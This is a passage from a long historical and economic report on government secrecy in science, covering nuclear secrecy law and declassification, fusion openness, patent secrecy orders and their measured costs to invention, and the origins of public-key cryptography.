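A bomb can't be finished until both the design and the material are ready. If a rival needs three years for the design and four for the material, stealing the design saves no time unless it also helps the rival make the material faster. If the design would take five years, stealing it could save one. Stolen information helped the Soviets with both, since Kurchatov learned which kinds of reactor and separation plant the Americans had chosen. But the Soviets still needed uranium ore, which is a good reason to think Groves's uranium purchases delayed them at least as much as his security rules did.

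The hydrogen bomb supports this view. The Soviets tested a two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans. They had taken four years to match the first atomic bomb, even though they had its design. According to Holloway, there is no sign that they stole a working hydrogen bomb design. By then, though, they had reactors, experienced staff and a government that was paying attention.

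The information the Soviets stole on the hydrogen bomb was misleading. In 1948 Fuchs gave them an American concept that later proved unworkable. Zeldovich's group received it, while a second group under Igor Tamm did not. One of Tamm's students, Andrei Sakharov, devised a different, layered design, which the Soviets tested successfully in 1953. With only two groups to compare, the second group's success could easily be due to chance or Sakharov's talent, but a stolen idea can clearly send researchers in the wrong direction.

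Secrecy can also hide the fact that a weapon is possible, or that anyone is trying to build it. This was one of its main purposes against Germany. The National Counterintelligence Center says Manhattan Project security aimed, among other things, to make Germany less likely to speed up its own programme. German physicists heard rumours, but no German spy got inside the project, and Germany never made the bomb a priority. American secrecy cannot fully explain that low priority, because the German army had already doubted that a bomb would be ready in time for the war.

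Once a weapon has been used, the fact that it works is no longer secret. In May 1945, after years of excellent intelligence, Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the country's highest priority. Spies had told him how a bomb might work, but Hiroshima proved that it did, and no one could dismiss that as disinformation. Steury calls the advantage of this certainty "incalculable". The certainty mattered most to the people who controlled the money, since Soviet engineers still pursued several routes to bomb material at once, as the Americans had.

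Sometimes learning that a rival intends to build a weapon is enough to make a country pursue the same weapon. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists told Beria that a hydrogen bomb was probably possible, and he did nothing about it. On 31 January 1950 President Truman announced that the United States would work on one, although the Americans did not yet have a design that worked. By late February Stalin had signed decrees for a Soviet hydrogen bomb.

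## Why did nuclear secrecy outlast the war, and what was opened again?

The physicists who withheld their papers in 1940 expected to publish them eventually, and the Army designed its secrecy rules for a war against Germany and Japan. By September 1945 both countries had surrendered, and the public knew that atomic bombs worked. Yet in August 1946 Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent, and the legal category it created for nuclear information still exists.

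Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) is the main history of nuclear secrecy. As Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* explains, he divides the story into three periods. During the war, the scientists' self-censorship gave way to the Army's compartmentalisation. In the early Cold War, the government tried to separate dangerous from safe knowledge by law. From the 1960s onwards, people outside the government increasingly challenged that system.

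Some scientists had wanted less secrecy. In a secret memorandum of July 1944, Niels Bohr argued that relying on continued secrecy was a mistake and that countries would have to be open with each other. Bohr met both Roosevelt and Churchill but could not persuade them, as Wellerstein notes in *Documents from Restricted Data*. Edward Teller wrote a year later that lifting the secrecy, at least on the broad issues, was the only cause he felt entitled to take up. He continued to oppose secrecy throughout the decades he spent designing weapons.

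### What the Army published, and why

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released Henry Smyth's account of the bomb project, usually called the Smyth Report. Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, calls the report "one of the more improbable things to come out of World War II".

Groves commissioned the Smyth Report for the sake of security. According to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, officials began planning their publicity in early 1944 and thought that releasing some information would make it easier to protect the rest. After Hiroshima, reporters would question thousands of people who had worked on the project, and an official account showed those people what they could discuss. In his foreword, Groves warned readers not to ask for more and threatened anyone who disclosed or obtained further secrets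 with "severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

British officials, whose consent the Americans needed, strongly resisted publication at a meeting in the office of the Secretary of War days before the bombing of Hiroshima. President Truman made the final decision after both bombs had fallen.

Smyth and Groves's adviser Richard Tolman wrote rules for what could go in. Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification, reproduces them. A piece of information had to pass three tests:

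1. It helped readers understand the project as a whole, or it was of real use to American scientists.
2. Competent scientists already knew it, or could guess it from what was known and the fact that the project had succeeded.
3. It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a group of fifteen competent scientists, at most five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year.

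The third test treats secrecy as a way of costing a rival time. If fifteen people could find something out in a year, hiding it would cost the Soviet Union at most fifteen person-years of work, which was very little for a state that could put hundreds of thousands of people on a bomb. The rules let through the basic physics of fission and the general idea of each production method. They kept back how to build a bomb, and the report did not mention implosion. (The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz has argued that this is one reason people remember the bomb as an achievement of physicists. Much of the chemistry and engineering was still secret, so Smyth could not describe it.)

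### The scientists' rules for releasing the rest

Scientists wanted to publish more of their wartime work, and contractors pressed the Army to declassify their reports. In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to propose a declassification policy. Tolman's committee included J. Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Harold Urey.

The committee did not believe that hiding scientific information could contribute to national security in the long run. It accepted that there might be good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years on. So the right amount of secrecy depended on when the next war would come, which the committee could not know.

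The committee sorted the project's subjects into those to release at once, those that might be released later and those to keep secret. A laboratory director and an independent expert would check each document against a written guide. Because the guide revealed the outline of the whole project, the committee recommended giving each checker only the relevant part. Wellerstein points out that the system released documents rather than ideas. It also distinguished between degrees of danger, which the wartime rules had not.

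At first the Army refused to release anything that the guide did not explicitly list as unclassified. The scientists objected that their judgement was supposed to count, and won. By the end of 1946 they had declassified about 500 documents, which many outside scientists considered insignificant. Four senior reviewers told Groves in August 1946 that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to do so for even a year or two was bad for the country.

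### Secret from birth

Congress had just decided otherwise. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, would have left basic research free and restricted only related technical information. But legislators found it hard to separate the two. Early in 1946 they also learned of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States, and worried that the existing Espionage Act was too weak. Quist adds that the controls met less resistance than they would have before the war because many leading academic scientists had by then spent years working under secrecy.

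The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946. It defined Restricted Data as "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. It also banned exchanges of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy, which shut Britain out.

Ordinary military information becomes classified when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is classified from the moment it exists, and officials can only decide whether to release it. This holds even if the government does not own the information. A private inventor who thought of a better way to enrich uranium would have created Restricted Data, and might lack the clearance to possess her own notes.

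The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian body, could release Restricted Data only if it determined that publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Its second director of classification found it hard to conclude this about almost anything. An official might be blamed for releasing a reactor design if it reached Moscow, but could not easily be blamed for withholding it, because the engineers who might have used it did not know it existed.

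By 1950 the commission itself was applying a more practical test to much of its information, asking whether release would help the American programme more than an enemy's. In 1954 Congress relaxed the law to allow release that posed no "undue risk", mainly because companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. In 1955 and 1956 the commission reviewed 30,773 secret reports, declassified about a third and moved many of the others to a lower level of secrecy.

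The Department of Energy, which later took over this work, said that all basic atomic science was public by 1953 and all information on civilian nuclear power by 1959. About half of the information on separating uranium isotopes was public by 1989, and about half of that on weapon technology by 1993. The government eventually made something like the distinction in McMahon's first draft, but science was secret by default until officials declassified it.

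### Can the law bind outsiders?

For decades the government rarely had to test whether it could enforce the Act against people who had never held a clearance. In 1950 the commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the late 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on centrifuges, and they did.

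In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, refused to withhold an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with no clearance who said he had worked it out from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the information was Restricted Data however he had obtained it.

On 9 March a federal judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication, and after a hearing he issued a longer-lasting injunction. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing publication might contribute to nuclear war. He relied partly on a statement in favour of censorship from Bethe, whose own article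 the commission had cut. Morland's *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder correspondence* describes how Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, became the magazine's star witness.

The injunction lasted six months. In September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher, Chuck Hansen, that contained much the same information. The government dropped its case, and The Progressive ran Morland's article in November. No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret.

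The law can evidently delay publication by an outsider, but this injunction applied only to the magazine and those working with it, so anyone else who reached the same conclusions could still publish them. By suing, the government also revealed that Morland was close to the truth. It has still kept the power to classify privately generated information. Since 1998 the Secretary of Energy or the deputy has had to make each such decision personally and in writing. The first, in 2001, covered a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

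### Why opening the archive was hard

During the lawsuit, a man searching on behalf of the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret report on weapons in the public section of the Los Alamos library. He had found another there the year before. Reviewers had declassified both by mistake during a programme that examined nearly 2.8 million documents between 1971 and 1978 and released just over half.

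In early 1973 about twenty-five people at Los Alamos reviewed 388,092 documents in thirty-three days, or about one document per person per minute, assuming eight-hour days. Congress's auditors concluded that 6 per cent of the documents declassified there that year should have stayed secret. The Department of Energy put the share at 1 to 3 per cent for the programme as a whole. In response, the department ordered that all of the roughly 1.4 million released documents be treated as secret again until someone had re-examined them.

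After the Cold War, Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary made a more determined attempt at openness, releasing large amounts of nuclear information from 1993 to 1997. A review of Wellerstein's book in Secrecy News (2021), by someone peripherally involved in O'Leary's initiative, calls the initiative the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since the Smyth Report, and one that the book understates. A review group she set up recommended abolishing the rule that nuclear information is born secret, but Congress left the rule in place.

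Nuclear information was by then only part of a much larger secret archive. The historian Peter Galison tried to estimate its growth in *Removing Knowledge* (2004). American officials had reported 33 million classification decisions in 2001. At about ten pages each, that makes 330 million pages, more than five times what Harvard's libraries added in a year. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *Restricted Data* attributes to Galison the claim that eighty years of secret documents would overflow every library in the world, and puts the annual cost of classification at roughly $20 billion.

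Galison's figures are useful for scale but are a poor guide to how much science is hidden. He assumes ten pages per document, many of the documents repeat secrets from older ones, and most are not scientific.

In 1997 a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported to Congress on secrecy across the government. It estimated that more than 1.5 billion pages over twenty-five years old were still classified. It concluded that officials classified too much, which left policymakers badly informed and made the important secrets harder to protect. Moynihan described secrecy as a form of regulation in which "the citizen does not even know that he or she is being regulated". The commission wanted a law limiting what officials could classify and for how long, but Congress never passed one.

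### Controlled fusion

Research on fusion power is one large field that did become almost completely open, and early enough for us to see what followed. Fusion, which powers the sun and hydrogen bombs, releases energy by joining light nuclei, such as those of heavy hydrogen, into heavier ones. To use it in a power station, engineers must heat the fuel to around a hundred million degrees and keep it hot and dense long enough to get more energy out than they put in.

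No solid container could hold such a fuel. But at that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, so a magnetic field can keep it off the walls. In the simplest early machines, called pinches, a strong current through the plasma created a field that squeezed it inwards. If the column of plasma bends slightly, though, the field becomes stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out. The plasma could hit the wall within millionths of a second.

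By the early 1950s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were all working in secret on controlled fusion. Fusion was associated with the hydrogen bomb, and a fusion reactor would produce neutrons that could make plutonium. Soviet officials considered the subject so important that one physicist who had written early reports on it lost his permission to work on it.

In April 1956 the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin visited Britain and took the physicist Igor Kurchatov with them. He lectured to about 300 physicists at Harwell, Britain's main nuclear laboratory, on six years of Soviet fusion research, with equations and photographs. ITER's *60 years ago*, a history page from the international fusion project in France, reports that the Soviets had followed very similar lines to the British and Americans. They had built the same kinds of pinch device and had the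 same trouble with them. Because each country had kept its research secret, all three had paid for much of the same work.

Many American officials suspected a trick to get naive physicists to reveal secrets. In Britain, a member of parliament asked within days whether the country would now publish its own results. The minister, R. A. Butler, said only that he hoped the exchange had been valuable to everyone (Hansard, 1956). The American and British governments relaxed their rules in January 1958 and declassified all their research on controlled fusion on 30 August, just before a United Nations conference in Geneva where the leading fusion scientists from both sides of the Cold War met and compared their work.

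Openness did not prevent a famous mistake. Kurchatov had told his audience that neutrons from a pinch did not prove the plasma was hot enough for fusion, because electric fields could speed up a few nuclei and make them collide. In January 1958 Harwell announced that its machine ZETA had produced neutrons, and its director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 per cent certain they came from true fusion. Other Harwell physicists then measured the neutrons and found that their energy depended on their direction, as it would if electric fields were responsible. Harwell withdrew the claim in May.

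Ten years later, Western physicists doubted a Soviet result. At a conference in 1968, Lev Artsimovich's group reported that its tokamak had heated electrons to about ten million degrees and held the plasma far longer than other machines could. A tokamak is a ring-shaped device that confines plasma with a strong magnetic field from external magnets and the field of a current in the plasma itself. The Soviets had measured the temperature indirectly, and a small number of unusually fast electrons could have distorted the result.

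Artsimovich invited a British team from the Culham laboratory to check the plasma's temperature. The team took about five tons of equipment to Moscow and shone a powerful laser into the plasma. Electrons scatter the light, and those moving towards or away from the detector shift its colour. Electrons move faster in a hotter plasma, so the spread of colours widens with the square root of the temperature. At ten million degrees a typical electron moves at about 6 per cent of the speed of light, which makes the spread easy to see. In November 1969 the British and Soviet physicists reported in *Nature* that the plasma was about that hot.

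Within months Princeton had converted its main fusion machine into a tokamak, and most other countries followed. It is hard to imagine this happening under the rules of 1955, when a British physicist could not have known that the machine existed. But Soviet scientists had been publishing tokamak results for years before others believed them. Western laboratories changed course once people they trusted had measured the plasma with their own instruments.

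Even with this cooperation, fusion was much harder than its founders expected. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, scientists at the 1958 conference largely agreed that they could master fusion power within about two decades. Nearly seventy years later, there is still no fusion power station. Plasmas leaked heat in ways nobody had predicted, and the machines became enormous and expensive. Openness probably helped researchers find a better design some years sooner, but it could not make the physics easier.

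Opening fusion research also carried relatively little risk, since by 1958 it looked unlikely to help anyone build a weapon soon. The United States was slower to release its work on laser fusion, which compresses a pellet of fuel in a similar way to a hydrogen bomb. Some of that work stayed classified until the 1990s.

### Basic research after 1982

By the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was getting valuable technology from American universities. The government had already clashed with academics over public research on codes. In August 1982 Pentagon objections led researchers to withdraw over a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it began.

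That autumn a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*. The panel found that the Soviet Union was obtaining a lot of American technology, but very little of the damage came from universities or open publication. It thought the United States would be safer if it stayed ahead through its own achievements than if it tried to hide them.

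It recommended leaving most university research alone and classifying the little that clearly needed it. It would allow milder limits in a few cases in between, but only if the technology was moving fast and had direct military uses, and the information would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. The United States also had to be the only source, or the other sources had to guard the information equally well. This keeps much of the third test for the Smyth Report, since both sets of rules took account of how easily a rival could get the information elsewhere.

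In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which covered federally funded "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The National Academies quote its central rule that the results should "remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible" and that, where national security requires control, "classification is the only appropriate mechanism". An agency therefore has to classify the work or let researchers publish it, unless other laws impose restrictions.

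Agencies did not always follow it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Pentagon offices began restricting publication of unclassified research they funded. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research* describes a 2008 memorandum telling them to stop. The Pentagon issued a nearly identical one in 2010.

NSDD-189 still appears to be in force in 2026. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* calls it "still-current" but under pressure, mainly because of worries about China. The newer measures mostly regulate researchers rather than publication. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* lists disclosure requirements, compulsory training and bans on joining certain foreign talent programmes.

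Congress has also barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research that American universities do with listed foreign institutions, unless an official grants a waiver. The list now has 130 institutions, most of them in China. In August 2026 the Pentagon gave thirty universities two weeks to audit their foreign collaborations and end "problematic" ones, according to Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026). By 19 October universities were cutting ties (Peck, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, 2026).

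In the same month as the audit order, the White House promised in its *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) to protect sensitive research without "unduly slowing the pace of innovation". It also called for automated vetting of research proposals and continuous monitoring of funded projects, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). An American professor with a Pentagon grant for fundamental research can still publish openly, but without a waiver she can't use the grant to write a paper with a colleague at a listed university in Beijing.

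## What did secrecy cost inventors and scientists outside?

The American patent office can impose a secrecy order on an invention, even one developed without government money. The order forbids the inventor to describe the invention and stops the office from granting a patent. These orders provide some of the best evidence of how secrecy harms people outside a secret programme, because the office imposed them on some inventors but not on similar ones. Patents also leave a public record, so economists can trace which later inventions built on them.

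Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the largest batch, more than 11,000 orders from the Second World War.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940 Congress revived the patent office's First World War power to keep inventions secret. Examiners forwarded any application that seemed relevant to national defence to a panel from several agencies, including OSRD, the wartime research office. The patent office would order an application kept secret if one agency recommended it, but would lift the order only if all of them agreed. An inventor could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later, but had no right of appeal. From 1941, anyone who broke a secrecy order risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

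By June 1945 the patent office had issued 11,182 secrecy orders, roughly one for every twenty-five applications. In the worst years they covered over 60 per cent of patents on radar and on synthetic resins and rubber. The orders could also deprive inventors of rights abroad. National Cash Register risked losing its British rights to an invention because its American secrecy order prohibited it from pursuing an application in Britain.

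Most of the secrecy orders ended together on 30 November 1945. By the end of the year fewer than 800 remained, mainly on nuclear inventions. Gross searched the wartime files of three agencies and identified 8,475 secret applications, about three-quarters of the total. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents because the mass release did not apply to them.

### Fewer inventions built on them

Gross used citations to measure later inventions. Patent examiners checking whether an invention is new list earlier patents that resemble it, so a patent that many later ones cite probably started an active line of invention.

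Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. This is because officials picked important inventions to hide, not because secrecy made inventions more influential.

To get round this, Gross compared patents kept secret for a long time with those kept secret only briefly. A secrecy order delayed a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years, but had almost no effect on one filed in 1945, because the mass release came so soon. Suppose that secret patents would receive *s* more citations than public ones because officials chose important patents, and that secrecy reduces their citations by *c*. The gap between secret and public patents is then *s* − *c*₁₉₄₀ for the older group and *s* − *c*₁₉₄₅ for the newer one. Subtracting the first gap from the second leaves *c*₁₉₄₀ − *c*₁₉₄₅, the additional citations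 lost to longer secrecy.

Among inventors without OSRD contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely than comparable patents to be cited later, while those filed in 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The difference is 12.9 points, or about 15 per cent of the average citation rate of 86 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with the usual confidence interval running from about 4 to 22 points.

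The method assumes that *s* stayed the same throughout the war. Gross found no sign in the files that the standard changed, although the share of reviewed applications that officials made secret rose from about 25 per cent in 1941 to 40 per cent in 1945. The method would understate the harm from secrecy if officials had become less selective, and could overstate it if examiners had started forwarding only the stronger applications. Gross found no similar pattern among applications that officials reviewed but left public, which makes it less likely that selection explains the result.

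There is no measurable loss among OSRD's contractors or across all secret patents taken together. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention, especially with military suppliers, so others may have been able to build on their work despite the secrecy orders. The measured losses were among inventors who had no such arrangement.

The loss was also temporary. It was concentrated in patents that other people filed three or four years after the original, and had faded in patents filed later. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of inventions, after which people picked up the ideas again.

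American patents only began to print citations in February 1947, so the citation record misses many early citations to the older patents. Gross therefore also traced words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less afterwards than words from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944, which agrees with the citation evidence. But fewer than a hundred of the new words came from secret patents, so this is only modest support.

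### Firms that changed direction

An inventor who learns that the government may put her work under a secrecy order has a reason to try another field. Gross studied firms and other patent owners that had patented in a field before the war and received at least one secrecy order in it. He compared owners that had a large share of their wartime applications under orders with owners that had only a few.

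Going from almost no secret applications in a field to only secret ones lowered the chance of patenting there by 27 percentage points in 1946–50, 30 points in 1951–55 and 25 points in 1956–60, relative to before the war. For small patent owners, those with fewer than twenty pre-war patents, the drops were 67, 65 and 40 points. Large owners showed no clear effect.

Some firms may have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross doubts that this explains much, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. A bigger worry is that a firm counts as completely affected if it filed only one application in a field during the war and that application was made secret. Many such firms might never have filed again anyway. Demand for military technology also fell in 1945. Secrecy plausibly drove some small firms out of their fields, but these figures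 may well exaggerate how many.

Secrecy also seems to have kept some products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. The 1944 catalogue contained 50 of the 527 terms from public patents and none of the 45 from secret ones. By 1955 the shares were similar, at 81 of 527 and 6 of 45. If secrecy had made no difference, we would expect about four of the secret terms in the 1944 catalogue, so the result depends on the absence of about four words. Customers may also have lost little even where inventors lost sales, because rival products may have served the same purpose.

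### Did the secrets stay secret?

Gross also checked whether the policy kept sensitive technology out of print, by counting how often new words from patent titles appeared in books and in the text of other patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from public ones. Their use then rose sharply, and they stayed more common for at least ten years. In a summary for general readers, Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples.

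This is good evidence that wartime security as a whole limited what the public could read. It is weaker evidence that secrecy orders in particular did so, because journal editors and the research agencies were withholding the same subjects. Physicists had also discussed fission openly until 1940, so the word was already public. A lack of publications is also little evidence of what a rival knew, since the Soviet Union had spies at Los Alamos.

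### Secrecy orders in peacetime

Because the war was an unusual time, it is useful that economists have also studied secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The act made the wartime power permanent, but it allowed appeals and limited each order to a year unless an agency renews it. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) examines patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that the government had made secret and later released.

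Nobody outside can cite an invention while it is secret, so the economists counted later citations to the public patents that such inventions built on. Suppose a public patent describes a new antenna, and a second inventor improves it. If the second patent is published, other people can see where the work is heading and carry it further, but if the government hides it, they have only the original antenna to build on.

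The study matched original patents whose improvement became secret with ones whose improvement became public. Matched patents came from the same technology class and year, and had received the same number of citations by the time of the secrecy order. Restricting the sample to orders that lasted at least three years left 505 affected patents and 1,244 for comparison.

While the orders were in force, the affected patents received an average of 2.33 citations, compared with 3.72 for the comparison patents. After further adjustments, the economists put the loss at about 41 per cent. A statistical model better suited to small counts gave 29 per cent. When they counted patents with closely similar text instead of citations, the loss was about a quarter. The gap was still there five years after the orders ended.

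As a check, they looked at orders lasting less than a year. The patent office did not publish applications before granting them in this period, so such short orders should not have delayed anything. They found no significant effect, as expected.

Military contractors' citations fell by about 27 per cent relative to the average, while everyone else's fell by about 72 per cent. This fits the wartime pattern, in which insiders lost less. It also counts against the explanation that inventors near a secret field stop patenting or receive secrecy orders themselves, since that should mostly affect contractors. Most of the loss came from inventors more than 500 kilometres away, who were presumably less likely to hear about the work through colleagues.

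The study covers only inventions that the government eventually released, so it provides no evidence about those still secret. It also measures the effect on only one line of work. An engineer who would have improved the antenna may have improved something else instead, so the 40 per cent loss in follow-on inventions does not mean that invention as a whole fell by 40 per cent.

Evidence from a law that reduced secrecy also suggests that secrecy held back invention. From late 2000, the American patent office had to publish most applications after eighteen months, rather than when it granted them. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the change, fearing that earlier disclosure would discourage inventors. But patenting and research spending rose, according to an article by economists for CEPR, a European research network.

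### Scientists cut off after 1914

Patents are better evidence about technology than about basic science. For science, the best-known evidence comes from the First World War, which disrupted the exchange of journals between the two sides. Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years after the armistice.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on the best recent research from abroad with those who had relied on the best research from home. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that led to Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The loss was about twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1 per cent of research as for those who had depended on the top 3 per cent.

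The last result matters for secrecy because governments hide what they think is most important. Withholding a few excellent papers might do more harm than withholding many ordinary ones.

The comparison with a secret programme is loose, though. The journals were still published, and scientists could eventually obtain many of them. The war also ended visits and personal letters, and sent some scientists to the front. But the study covers whole disciplines that lost contact with some frontier research, while a secrecy order usually hides a single invention.

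### When money came with the secrecy

OSRD made much of its contractors' work secret, but it also funded that work. *Inventing the Endless Frontier* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) finds that areas with more OSRD-funded invention produced more patents in the same technologies than other areas for decades afterwards. They also gained more high-technology firms and jobs.

Wartime secrecy therefore did not stop these regions from benefiting. Contractors had trained staff, bought equipment and learned things they could use once the government lifted most of the restrictions. If the secrecy had lasted twenty years instead of five, the contractors would still have had the skills, but new firms could not have used much of the knowledge to make products.

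We cannot tell from the study whether secrecy helped or hurt, because the places that received secret contracts also received the money. Open contracts of the same size might have produced more growth, or they might have helped Germany. Some of the growth may also have come at the expense of other regions, since an engineer who moved from Ohio to Boston to work on radar was no longer inventing in Ohio.

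Together with the results on secrecy orders, this suggests that it matters a great deal whether someone is inside or outside the research programme. Wartime contractors got money and could sometimes share secrets, while small firms without contracts were instructed by letter to keep quiet.

### Why a whole secret field is harder to judge

None of these studies measures what happens when a government makes an entire field secret. Gross tried to get closer by comparing whole classes of patents. The classes with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, apart from a dip between 1946 and 1948. The overall damage may therefore have been small. But these fields also attracted the most military interest and money, so they might have grown even faster without the orders. Gross concludes that the data cannot settle the question.

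Hiding a whole field could do more harm than the studies of single patents suggest. Engineers can work around one secret antenna design by learning from others, but if all antenna research is secret, they have nothing recent to learn from, and newcomers may not know which problems are worth working on. If the secrecy lasts for decades, the people who understood the early work could also die before it ends.

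A large secret programme can still share results among its own members. If most people who could use a discovery already work inside the programme, outsiders may lose little. This was probably truer of bomb design than of penicillin, which many companies and hospitals could use.

Moving people into war work may also have harmed outside science more than keeping papers secret did. American patent applications had fallen by nearly half by 1943, as firms shifted people and materials into war production. Secrecy orders covered only about one application in twenty-five over the war. Those inventions were unusually important, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but most of the fall in applications by 1943 had causes other than secrecy.

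### How many orders are in force now?

The patent office must still issue a secrecy order whenever the head of an interested agency decides that disclosure would harm national security (Federal Register, 2025). These orders range from limits on exports alone to a ban on all disclosure, with the application treated as classified.

The office's own figures, collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, show a steady rise.

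| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders lifted | In force at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 |

*National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), an anonymous web article, reports 102 new secrecy orders in fiscal 2025, 30 lifted and 6,543 in force. A video discussion, *Your patent sucks*, gives the same total. Both sources are less reliable than the patent office, but adding the new orders to the official 2024 total and subtracting those lifted does give 6,543.

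The total is high mainly because agencies keep renewing old orders. New orders are rare by wartime standards. Between 2005 and 2015 the office issued 1,171 orders, about one for every 5,000 of the 5.8 million applications. The jump in 2024 came mostly from the Navy and the Air Force, and about four in ten of that year's new orders were of the mildest type.

Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The ones most like the wartime cases are "John Doe" orders, which the office imposes on private inventors when the government has no property interest in the invention. The office issued 25 of these in 2023, none in 2024 and, according to the video discussion, 18 in 2025. John Doe orders are legally doubtful for much the same reason as the injunction against *The Progressive*, since they stop private citizens from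 publishing their own ideas.

An inventor whose secrecy order ends can receive a patent, though by then the invention may be decades old. In 2018 the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released that year had received one, and the patent office said it had no record of any.

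## What does cryptography show about secret and open work on one problem?

The patent studies compared hidden inventions with similar public ones. Cryptography, the science of codes, allows a closer comparison, because secret agencies and open researchers several times made the same discovery independently. The main agencies are Britain's Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) and the American National Security Agency (NSA), which both read foreign messages and protect those of their own governments.

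### A lock that anyone can close

In traditional encryption, the sender and receiver share a secret key, usually a long number, which they have to exchange safely beforehand. A network of 1,000 people needs 499,500 keys if each pair has its own. James Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that managing keys had become a problem for the armed forces by the 1960s.

Public-key encryption lets people send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, compares it to a padlock. Bob leaves open padlocks at post offices, and anyone can snap one shut on a box addressed to him, but only Bob has the key to open it.

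The best-known mathematical padlock is RSA, named after its inventors Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. It relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy, but working out which primes someone multiplied can be very hard. With tiny numbers it works like this:

1. Bob picks the primes 5 and 11 and multiplies them to get 55. He publishes 55 and the number 3.
2. Alice wants to send him the number 8. She raises it to the power 3, which gives 512, and divides by 55. The remainder is 17, and she sends that.
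3. Bob subtracts one from each of his primes to get 4 and 10. He needs a number that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by either of them. Seven works, because 3 × 7 = 21.
4. He raises 17 to the power 7, which gives 410,338,673, and divides by 55. The remainder is 8, Alice's message.

An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and 17, but needs Bob's primes to recover the original message. Anyone can split 55 into 5 and 11, but nobody has published a way for ordinary computers to do the same in a reasonable time when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

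### The same discovery twice

Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, assumed like everyone else that two people could not communicate securely without a shared secret, until he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. Its unknown author had proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver could subtract it. Ellis realised that secrecy was possible if the receiver took part in the encryption, and in January 1970 he proved that it could work in principle, using look-up tables too large to use in practice.

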